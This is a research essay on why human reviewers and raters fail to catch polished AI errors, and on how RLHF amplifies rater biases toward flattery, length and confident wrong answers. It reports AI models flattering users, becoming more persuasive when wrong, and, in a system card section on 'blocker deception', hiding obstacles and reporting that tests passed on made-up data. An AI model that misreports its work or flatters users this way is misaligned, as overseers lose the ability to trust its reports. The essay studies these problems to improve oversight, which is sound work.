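People can enjoy a flattering answer without believing it, or believe an answer they dislike. In romance scams, liking can outlast belief. One of Whitty's interviewees had grown close to a diplomat whom the scammer had invented, and said, "I miss his friendship even now." Preference data record only which answer a person chose, so they cannot separate liking from belief. The crowdworkers who preferred an agreeing answer may have believed it, or may have found it better written or kinder.

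Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured both. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged all of these posters in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases on average.

The researchers then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people read a dispute of this kind, imagined themselves as the person asking, and saw an AI reply that either endorsed or did not endorse what that person had done. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds with a chatbot set to be either sycophantic or not. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the sycophantic AI, on scales from 1 to 7.

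| What people rated | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| How right they had been | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.46 |

People were also more willing to return to the sycophantic AI and trusted it more, by about 0.3 points in the second experiment. Ratings of response quality and willingness to return mainly measure liking, although people may also rate a response more highly because they believe it. Their ratings of how right they had been measure whether they accepted what the AI told them, and their trust ratings measure belief in the source. The sycophantic AI therefore raised both liking and belief.

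The first row has the largest differences, so the replies may have affected people's view of the dispute more than their opinion of the AI. This comparison is rough, because a one-point change may not mean the same thing on every scale.

The experiments compared an AI that took the person's side with one that did not, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from approval raising people's opinion of themselves and how much from criticism lowering it. Endorsing someone's actions also combines agreement with praise, and the two may work differently. The results may not carry over to a factual question, such as one about ibuprofen, because a dispute with a friend has no answer to look up. To test that, researchers could add a line of praise to a right and a wrong answer, then ask people separately which answer they prefer and how likely each is to be correct.

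### Raters and users

A hired rater usually judges a reply to someone else's question, so the rater gets no pleasure from praise in the reply and has no opinion of their own to defend. This should make raters harder to flatter than users. But a rater can still reward flattery, for example because the instructions ask for a warm style.

In Sharma and colleagues' misconception experiment, the crowdworkers rated answers but were not the users who held the misconceptions, so flattery is unlikely to explain why they preferred a false answer when they did. They were probably persuaded by the argument or the writing.

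In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the sycophantic AI had a larger effect on people who imagined someone else's dispute than on those who discussed their own. This does not fit the idea that personal involvement makes people easier to sway. It may be because people already had settled views about their own conflicts, but the two experiments also used different disputes and formats. People who imagine being the user are also not quite in a rater's position.

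Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared three sets of human preferences. Chatbot Arena collects votes from members of the public who try out two models. For HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. Community Alignment used annotators in five countries and set out to capture diverse values. The researchers had an AI model grade how far each response agreed with the user, then calculated:

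Margin = share of comparisons where the preferred response agreed more − share where it agreed less

A positive margin means that people tended to prefer the more agreeable response. The table gives the margins in percentage points.

| User's claim | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
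| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the overall preference for agreement was harmless, because people favoured responses that agreed with valid claims. This weakens the explanation that models became sycophantic because raters like agreement in general. But the third row suggests that users and raters differ. When the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement much more than the crowdworkers did, and Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured disagreement.

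Between low-stakes and high-stakes claims, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points among Chatbot Arena's voters but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 among the crowdworkers. People may most want reassurance about serious problems of their own, while paid raters may take more care when someone else's question is serious.

However, the crowdworkers had the highest margin when all claims were pooled, so they did not resist agreement in general. The three datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions, any of which could have produced these gaps. A direct test would have the same people judge replies to their own questions and to strangers' questions. Until someone runs one, the main evidence that hired raters are harder to flatter is how they judged moral and personal claims.

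## Time pressure, rare errors and a long good record

Even a rater who resists flattery has to review many answers in a shift, most of them correct. Short deadlines, rare errors and a system's good record can each lead people to check less and rely more on cues.

### Time limits

Lyu, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility*, tested whether a time limit makes people worse at spotting scams. They asked 170 users of the Chinese messaging app WeChat to judge 16 short scenarios, half of them scams. Some scams promised a gain and others threatened a loss, like the call to Daniel about his missed jury duty. Half of the participants had a time limit for each scenario, set at roughly the average time the other half had taken to judge it.

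Sensitivity (d′) was 2.49 without the time limit and 1.70 with it. These figures appear to sum each person's scores for the two types of scam, so they are not comparable with d′ values from other studies. The limit made people worse at recognising the threatening scams but had no significant effect on the tempting ones. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people notice a promise of easy money at a glance, while a threat lacks this giveaway and takes longer to assess. If so, time limits should do the most harm when reviewers face polished AI errors, which also lack an obvious warning sign.

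The scores are rough because each person judged only four scams of each type. The paper is also inconsistent about which way the rating scale runs, which makes the scoring hard to check.

Time limits also affect people who can use a chatbot. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to sometimes give the right answer and sometimes the tempting wrong one.

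In the second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had a 30-second limit for each puzzle. On a puzzle without the chatbot, 47 percent of people with unlimited time answered correctly, compared with 33 percent of those with the limit. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on the puzzles it got wrong was 20 percent with unlimited time and 12 percent with the limit.

But both groups followed the chatbot's wrong answers about three-quarters of the time, and the limit did not make people consult it more often. The main difference was that people in a hurry who rejected a wrong answer found the right one themselves less often. The researchers counted unanswered puzzles as wrong, so some people may have run out of time. A rater comparing two answers could do better under the same limit, because rejecting the wrong one may be enough.

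Deadlines may also affect judgement over months. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 software engineering students during a semester-long team project. Some described relying on AI until they could no longer understand their own code. In their accounts, deadlines, unfamiliar technology and the expectation that they would use AI contributed to this reliance. Relaxed deadlines helped some of them regain their judgement, but they also had a lecture and a lab on working with AI, so it is unclear how much the extra time helped.

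### Mental load

The evidence on doing two things at once is weaker. Nasser, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, had 50 students sort emails into trustworthy and suspicious on one screen while directing simulated trains on another. The students did not get worse at detecting phishing as the number of railway lines rose from two to three and then four over 15 minutes. Their detection tended to improve, but the trend was not significant (p = 0.06).

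The experiment does not show that mental load is harmless. Every student had at least two railway lines to manage, so there was no comparison with undivided attention. The load always increased in the same order, so practice with the emails could have hidden its effect. The students could also slow down when the trains demanded more attention, which a rater on a timer cannot do. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, a second task did make adults worse at judging speakers.

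Students who did well on a separate test of recognising the features of phishing emails scored 0.54 for detection, compared with 0.46 for the rest. Relying on cues is therefore not always a mistake, since a skilled judge knows which ones are informative.

### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of bad items when those items are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 by asking people to look for tools among pictures of other objects. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed about 7 percent of the tools. When only one picture in 100 did, they missed about 30 percent. After follow-up experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues concluded that rarity mainly changes people's criterion, making them more willing to decide that nothing is there.

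Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, found the same effect with email. Participants in a simulated clerical job handled 300 emails, of which 1, 5 or 20 percent were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1 percent rate, when each person received only three. The researchers describe a "prevalence paradox" in which automatic filters make attacks rarer, which makes people more likely to miss the ones that remain.

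Neither experiment used AI outputs, but someone reviewing a model that is nearly always right is in a similar position, unless the organisation plants errors to make them more common. The effect probably matters less for raters who compare two answers, because they have to choose one even when both look fine.

### How polish and rarity combine

Signal detection theory can show what happens when errors are both polished and rare. Let c be the reviewer's criterion, measured from the peak of the sound answers in the same units as d′. Then:

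- Share of bad outputs caught = Φ(d′ − c)
- Share of good outputs rejected = Φ(−c)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of x. The table applies these formulas to 1,000 outputs, 20 of them bad.

| Errors | d′ | c | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs rejected | Bad outputs accepted, out of 20 | Correct decisions, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% | 3 | 841 |
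| Polished | 1 | 1 | 50% | 16% | 10 | 835 |
| Polished, with a reviewer used to few errors | 1 | 1.5 | 31% | 7% | 14 | 921 |

The reviewer catches only half of the polished errors and rejects 16 percent of the good outputs. If errors are rare and the reviewer gradually becomes less suspicious, the catch rate falls to 31 percent. Yet this reviewer makes the most correct decisions of the three, because nearly all the outputs are good.

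A reviewer may become less suspicious because their suspicions are so rarely correct. In the first row, the reviewer rejects about 172 outputs, and 155 of them are fine. A reviewer who hears complaints about those rejections has a reason to let more through.

Better models may therefore improve the final results less than expected. Suppose an older model makes 100 clumsy errors in 1,000 outputs, and a reviewer who catches 84 percent of them lets 16 through. A newer model makes 20 polished errors in the same number of outputs, and a reviewer who catches 31 percent of them lets 14 through. Although the newer model makes a fifth as many errors, almost as many reach users as before.

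### When checking less is rational

A long run of correct outputs can make checking seem wasteful. Automation complacency is the tendency to scrutinise an automated system less as trust in it grows. It overlaps with the prevalence effect in that a complacent reviewer may need more evidence to reject an output, but the reviewer may also skip checks altogether.

People take a tool's record into account, though not always by trusting it too much. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans an AI tool that attempted ten diagrams and failed on one, three or five of them. The participants then bid for chances to use the tool, earning 50 cents whenever it produced the right diagram. Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

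If the tool kept succeeding at the same rate, each chance would be worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five. People who had seen the best record were therefore more cautious than that record seemed to justify, perhaps because they doubted their own ability to instruct the tool. Failures on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than failures on hard ones. The experiment measured willingness to use the tool, not how carefully people would have checked its work.

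Checking less is rational when a check costs more than it is likely to save. A check is worth making if:

Chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × cost of the error > cost of the check

Suppose 2 percent of outputs are wrong, and a five-minute check finds half of the errors. One check in 100 then prevents an error, so checking is worthwhile if an error does more harm than losing 500 minutes of work. If only 0.2 percent of outputs are wrong, that threshold rises to 5,000 minutes, or about 83 hours. At that error rate, it would make sense to stop checking routine meeting notes, but not advice that could damage someone's kidneys.

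The best criterion also depends on costs:

Best c = d′/2 + ln(R)/d′

R is the share of good outputs times the harm from rejecting one, divided by the share of bad outputs times the harm from accepting one. For the polished errors in the table, a criterion of 1.5 is best if accepting a bad output does about 18 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. If it does 100 times as much harm, the best criterion is about −0.2, and the reviewer would catch 89 percent of errors but reject 58 percent of good work. Few organisations could work that way, so a reviewer in this position would benefit more from a better method of checking than from extra suspicion.

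Reviewers can also underestimate how often the system is wrong. The last reviewer in the table notices about six of the 20 errors, and could conclude that the model errs 0.6 percent of the time instead of 2 percent. If they then check less, they will notice fewer errors, and the record will look even better.

A run of successes also has to be long to prove much. A model that is wrong 3 percent of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of getting 100 answers in a row right. Its record on easy questions may not carry over to hard ones, and an update can change how often it fails. Investment scammers deliberately create a good record with small early gains. Even a reviewer who knows the true error rate may check too little, because checking takes their own time while someone else suffers from the mistake.

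### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

People can defer to an AI system that has no track record with them. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could get advice from an AI model. The researchers chose a model and questions that made the advice almost always wrong, so that following it could not be explained as sensible reliance on an accurate tool.

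In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, and people with access to it declined 6 percent. Because the model sometimes failed to respond, the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers it had produced earlier. The rates were then 44 percent without AI and 3 percent with access to it.

The next three experiments added an incentive for some participants, who gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically. The table shows percentages of all questions.

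| Experiment | Incentive | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Third | Yes | 21 | 2 | 33 | 17 |
| Fourth, with reminders of the incentive | No | 32 | 2 | 28 | 11 |
| Fourth, with reminders of the incentive | Yes | 41 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| Fifth, with automatic advice | No | 35 | 1 | 27 | 7 |
| Fifth, with automatic advice | Yes | 39 | 7 | 27 | 14 |

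Across these three experiments, 27.5 percent of answers were correct without AI or incentives, compared with 9.2 percent with AI. In the third experiment, people also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Without incentives, the average was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. People with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers they would otherwise have given.

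The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of incentives on people's willingness to decline, but they found no sign of this. Incentives raised that willingness slightly, if at all, whether or not people had AI. But incentives made people with AI more accurate in all three experiments. When people could choose whether to see the advice, they asked for it less often if money was at stake. When the advice appeared automatically, incentives still doubled accuracy from 7 to 14 percent, so some people must have overridden it.

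Even so, people in the fourth experiment who had AI and an incentive lost about 6 cents per question on average, going by the published percentages. They would have lost nothing by declining every question. The incentives were small, and larger ones might have worked better. Marcoccia and colleagues also cite research from 2000 in which holding people accountable for accuracy reduced their over-reliance on automated aids.

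Participants had no way of knowing that the advice was nearly always wrong. Many had probably used chatbots that were usually right, and may have expected the same here. Nobody has tested whether people are as reluctant to say "I don't know" when the advice is usually correct. The results show that people may not recognise when a system is answering questions it doesn't handle well, and that having an answer available can make them far too confident.

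Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In their first experiment, 359 people solved the puzzles with or without access to the chatbot. People without access got 45.8 percent right. Those with access got 71.0 percent right when the chatbot was set to answer correctly and 31.5 percent when it was set to answer wrongly. People who consulted it followed its wrong answers about 80 percent of the time. Access also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 percent, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

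The 80 percent figure probably exaggerates surrender. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and people working alone missed more than half of the puzzles. Some participants may have worked out the same wrong answer themselves and then seen the chatbot agree. If the chatbot was right half of the time, people with access to it got about 51 percent of the puzzles right overall, slightly more than people without it. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring can be sensible when the system is better than the person.

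In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers and 8 percent of its right ones, compared with 20 and 12 percent for the other participants. A rough calculation from these rates puts their sensitivity, or ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, at 1.2, against 0.3 for the others. Greater suspicion alone would have made them reject more right answers too. Because they received both the money and the feedback, the experiment cannot separate the two effects, but most reviewers get no such feedback.

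### Twice as much code to review

Software companies offer some evidence that people can check AI's work less without an obvious loss of quality. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before the company adopts them). The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

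Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The total number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of people reviewing grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. AI tools took over much of the reviewing.

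The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly, when it should have risen if important errors had been slipping through. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two. The company may have cut reviews that rarely found anything, in which case it was right to check less.

However, a reversal happens only if someone notices a problem and decides to undo the change. Developers often repair faulty code with another change instead, and some faults take months to appear. He and colleagues note that counting reversals misses defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. They see their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against a gradual one. Less human review could also keep the number of reversals low, because reviewers are among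 those who might notice a problem.

Reviewers may still read carefully when they read at all but have too much to cover, so the fall in human review does not necessarily mean that they became complacent about AI. After the mandate, AI-written pull requests at the company were as likely as others of similar size to get a human review, and they drew about 9 percent more comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds with AI-written code than with code written by humans.

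Evidence from open-source projects is also mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared in an analysis weighted by contributor, so it may depend more on who submits AI-written code than on how reviewers treat it.

Handing review to AI may not relieve the strain of having too much to review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found no support for the idea that using AI for review removes that strain. Interviews suggested that people may turn to AI reviewers because they are already overloaded, so the survey does not show that the tools are useless.

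### Problems that a report leaves out

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may miss a problem that the AI never mentions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this problem, which it calls "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

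Suppose a model has to test a billing program on last year's invoices but cannot find the file. It makes up some invoices, runs the tests on them and reports that every test passed. Every sentence in the report could be true, and nothing in it would look odd. A reviewer would discover the problem only by asking which invoices the model used or by looking at the test files.

More suspicion would not help a reviewer who reads only the report, because a false report of successful tests looks the same as an honest one. Similarly, a rater who has never heard of ibuprofen's risk to the kidneys will not notice that the polished answer leaves out the warning.

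## How raters' errors are learned and amplified in training

When many raters slightly prefer polished answers like that one, training can turn their preference into a much stronger tendency in the model.

### From comparisons to scores

Developers usually convert comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each answer has a score, and the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

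P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. It gives 50 percent when the scores are equal and approaches 100 percent as A's lead grows.

Suppose that raters respond to only two features of an answer, and that each feature counts as 1 if the answer has it and 0 if it doesn't:

Score = 1.0 × correctness + 0.6 × polish

These imaginary raters care more about correctness than about polish, but they still make many mistakes.

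| First answer | Second answer | Difference in scores | Chance that a rater prefers the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, polished | Wrong, plain | 1.6 | 83% |
| Correct, plain | Wrong, plain | 1.0 | 73% |
| Wrong, polished | Wrong, plain | 0.6 | 65% |
| Correct, plain | Wrong, polished | 0.4 | 60% |

Raters choose a correct plain answer over a wrong polished one only 60 percent of the time. The reward model has to infer their weights from such choices, and with enough comparisons it would learn both the weight on correctness and the 0.6 on polish. The problem is that by modeling raters' preferences accurately, it would also reward polish in wrong answers.

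Collecting more comparisons would not remove the weight on polish. Suppose tired raters choose at random in a fifth of cases. The 73 percent in the table falls to 68 and the 60 percent to 58, so the scores move closer together, but polish keeps about the same weight relative to correctness. Random errors like these make the scores less precise, and more data makes up for that. An error that raters share pushes the scores in one direction however many raters there are.

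*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) argues that if many raters work under the same stressful conditions, their preferences could shift together. Developers who check quality by looking for disagreement between raters would miss the shift, because the raters would agree. This is still a hypothesis, and most public evidence of strain in this kind of work comes from people who screen harmful content, not from people who compare answers.

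### From scores to a trained model

Developers next train the AI model to produce answers with higher scores, while limiting how far it may move from its original behaviour. Under ideal conditions, the result is:

New probability of an answer = original probability × e^(reward/τ) ÷ Z

The reward is the score from the reward model, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The number τ (tau) sets how far training may move the model. A smaller τ allows a bigger move.

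If a model cannot answer a question, all its answers are wrong and training can change only how polished they are. If 30 percent are polished at first and τ is 0.2, a polished answer's probability is multiplied by e^(0.6/0.2), or about 20, before rescaling, while a plain answer's is multiplied by 1. The shares of 30 and 70 become weights of about 603 and 70, so about 90 percent of the answers are polished after training. The figure would be 44 percent with τ at 1 and 99 percent with τ at 0.1.

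When both answers were wrong, raters preferred the polished one to the plain one only 65 percent of the time, but the trained model produces polished answers 90 percent of the time. Suppose a reviewer accepts 16 percent of clumsy errors and 50 percent of polished ones, as in the earlier example of polished and rare errors. The reviewer would then accept about 47 percent of the model's wrong answers, up from about 26 percent before training, although the model's knowledge has not changed.

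The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Raters all give polish and correctness the same weights, and the two simply add up.
- The reward model has learned those weights exactly.
- Training reaches the best possible result under the limit that τ sets.
- The model already writes some polished wrong answers, and it never says that it doesn't know.

Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. The numbers are also invented, so the example shows how a modest preference can grow, but not how much it will grow in any real system.

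The same formula predicts a better result for questions the model can sometimes answer. If the model gets a question right 10 percent of the time, and polish is unrelated to correctness, training with the same τ would raise its accuracy to 94 percent. Training amplifies raters' preference for correct answers more than their preference for polish, because the preference for correct answers was stronger to begin with. But about 90 percent of the remaining errors would be polished. A developer could therefore see accuracy improve greatly while the remaining errors became harder to catch.

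### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the same formula to agreement with a user's mistake. They prove that training makes a model more sycophantic on a question exactly when its agreeing answers have a higher average exponential weight, e^(reward/τ), than its correcting answers. When training changes the model only slightly, the condition is that the agreeing answers have a higher average reward.

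A majority of raters favouring agreement does not guarantee that result. If raters slightly prefer agreement in most comparisons but overwhelmingly reject it in a few, those few can outweigh the others, because the Bradley-Terry model assigns a very large score difference to a near-unanimous choice.

To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of questions.

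The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, this optimisation for approval made the chosen answer sycophantic more often on the large minority of questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the rest. A fully trained model was still more sycophantic overall than the one it started from.

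Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, because they may share the misconception. They did not test this, but it would fit Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement with invalid moral claims much more than crowdworkers did.

### What reward models overvalue

The worked example assumed that the reward model copies raters' preferences exactly. In practice, it can exaggerate them, and researchers first showed this in detail for answer length. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained models on three sets of comparisons and measured how much of the improvement in reward came from longer answers. The table gives lengths in tokens.

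| Source of the preferences | Longer answer preferred in the data | Correlation of reward with length | Average length before and after training | Reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons of answers to general questions | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Votes on a technical question site | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| Preferences generated by an AI model | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

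In the first row, people chose the longer answer only slightly more often than chance, but the reward model learned to score answers largely by length. The trained model's answers more than doubled in length, which accounted for almost all of its higher reward.

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. AI judges preferred the resulting model's answers to the original model's 56 percent of the time on the first dataset, compared with 58 percent for normal training. The results were similarly close on the other two datasets. AI judges may favour length, but that can't fully explain these results, because when the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the original model, the judges did not clearly prefer it on two of the three datasets, even though it was longer than the length-trained model's answers. Longer answers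 can also be better because they contain more information.

A reward model probably relies on length because length is easy to detect. Singhal and colleagues found that their reward models had low confidence on most comparisons, and that their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer. When they balanced the human comparisons so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, barely above guessing, so it seems to have learned little from the comparisons besides a preference for length.

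*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models with people directly. The researchers used an AI model to rewrite answers so that one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement or vagueness) became stronger while the rest stayed roughly the same. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. The researchers then compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models and three general-purpose AI models acting as judges.

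The reward models favoured jargon and vagueness much more than people did, and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of those pairs. In the training data, when only one answer had jargon, people had chosen it just 54.4 percent of the time. Training again seems to have turned a small imbalance in the data into a strong preference.

Reward models did not exaggerate every human preference, however. They strongly favoured lists, but so did the people in the study, and their preference for flattering agreement was about the same as people's or slightly weaker. The AI judges chose the flattering answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people. Developers who replace human raters with AI judges to avoid human bias could therefore make flattery worse.

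Some of the disagreement between models and people may be noise, because the majority vote of three raters is a rough measure of what people prefer. The raters also had to justify their choices in writing, which may have made them more careful than raters on a short timer. If so, part of the gap between people and reward models comes from the difference between careful and hurried raters.

Besides correcting votes statistically for style, developers can train a reward model on examples that counter its bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote rejected answers to add a feature such as jargon, then trained reward models to prefer the other answer in each pair. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent on average. It fell most for vagueness and jargon, but rose slightly for lists and flattery, which the models had not overvalued before this training.

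Overcorrecting a bias in a reward model can create a new error. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on short and wordy correct answers to school maths problems. An older model favoured wordy answers, as Singhal and colleagues would have expected. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, penalised wordiness so much that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

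Fein and colleagues also tested how reward models score answers that express doubt. A good reward model should rank direct correct answers first, followed by hesitant correct answers, hesitant wrong answers and direct wrong answers. All five models scored direct wrong answers higher than hesitant wrong ones. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy at picking it over wrong answers fell by 22.6 percent on average. A model trained on such rewards would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right.

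The researchers reduced a reward model's penalty for hesitation by finding and removing the pattern in its internal activity that distinguishes hesitant from direct answers. The method also worked for length and for the order in which answers appeared. It did not work well for sycophancy, probably because no single pattern corresponds to agreeing with someone who is wrong.

Training may amplify a preference for familiarity in a similar way. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters favour familiar-sounding text, and argue that this is a main reason trained models give less varied answers. If so, the same tendency that makes repeated claims more believable to readers could also make models write more alike, so readers would see the same phrasing more often.

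### An experiment on misleading raters

Flaws in a reward model do not always mislead people. If a model wrote absurdly long answers, annoyed users would reject them. Wen and colleagues tested the more worrying possibility that training for approval makes wrong answers more convincing to real people. Their study dates from 2024 and used small models of about seven billion parameters each, so it is now best read as an early test.

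In the study, readers judged answers about a long passage and students judged programs, under the time limits described earlier. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after training. For the reading task, the researchers trained one version with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes and another with a reward model built from people's judgments of similar answers.

The researchers did not have enough human judgments to build a reward model for programs. In a pilot, people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward agreed with people's verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as people agreed with one another (0.63).

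Correctness barely changed in any of the three versions, but approval rose.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs approved, before training | Wrong outputs approved, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

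The judges put at least as much effort into evaluating the outputs produced after training. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. But training had changed the outputs. Before it, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent, and their invented quotations and statistics were more believable. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test that a student wrote. One such program passed only about a quarter of the full set of tests for its problem.

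### What the experiment left out

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found serious problems with the reading task. During training, the code cut each passage from about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500, which by their estimate left 86 to 88 percent of questions without the information needed to answer them. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded. When the three reran the original training, the model chose one option, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

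They then repeated the version of the reading experiment that used Chatbot Arena votes, but gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model, and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas the original study had found no improvement. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from giving the models the full passage.

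*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argued that training software often cuts long texts short, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to read it. This is a fair description of many raters, but the 2024 paper mentioned neither choice and presented its methods as standard practice. A company that wanted correct answers would normally include the passage in its reward model's input.

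The replication has gaps too. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part of the study with human judges, so nobody knows whether the 28 percent of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. They also looked for cases in which the reward rose while accuracy fell. This criterion would exclude a model that became more persuasive without becoming less accurate, which is roughly what Wen and colleagues reported.

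The worked example helps reconcile the two results. When the model had no way to find the right answer, training could only make it more persuasive. Once it had the passage, it could earn approval by being right, and it mostly did. The original study is therefore decent evidence about questions a model can't answer, but poor evidence about how often ordinary training has this effect.

The programming result has held up better. Chandna and colleagues found that the software also truncated about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged denser code. But they said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, and they did not rerun the programming part. Like most of the evidence on this question, the result comes from a single study, which had ten judges.

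### The GPT-4o update

The critics acknowledged that training for approval had already gone wrong in commercial systems. The best-documented case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

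OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including ones for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

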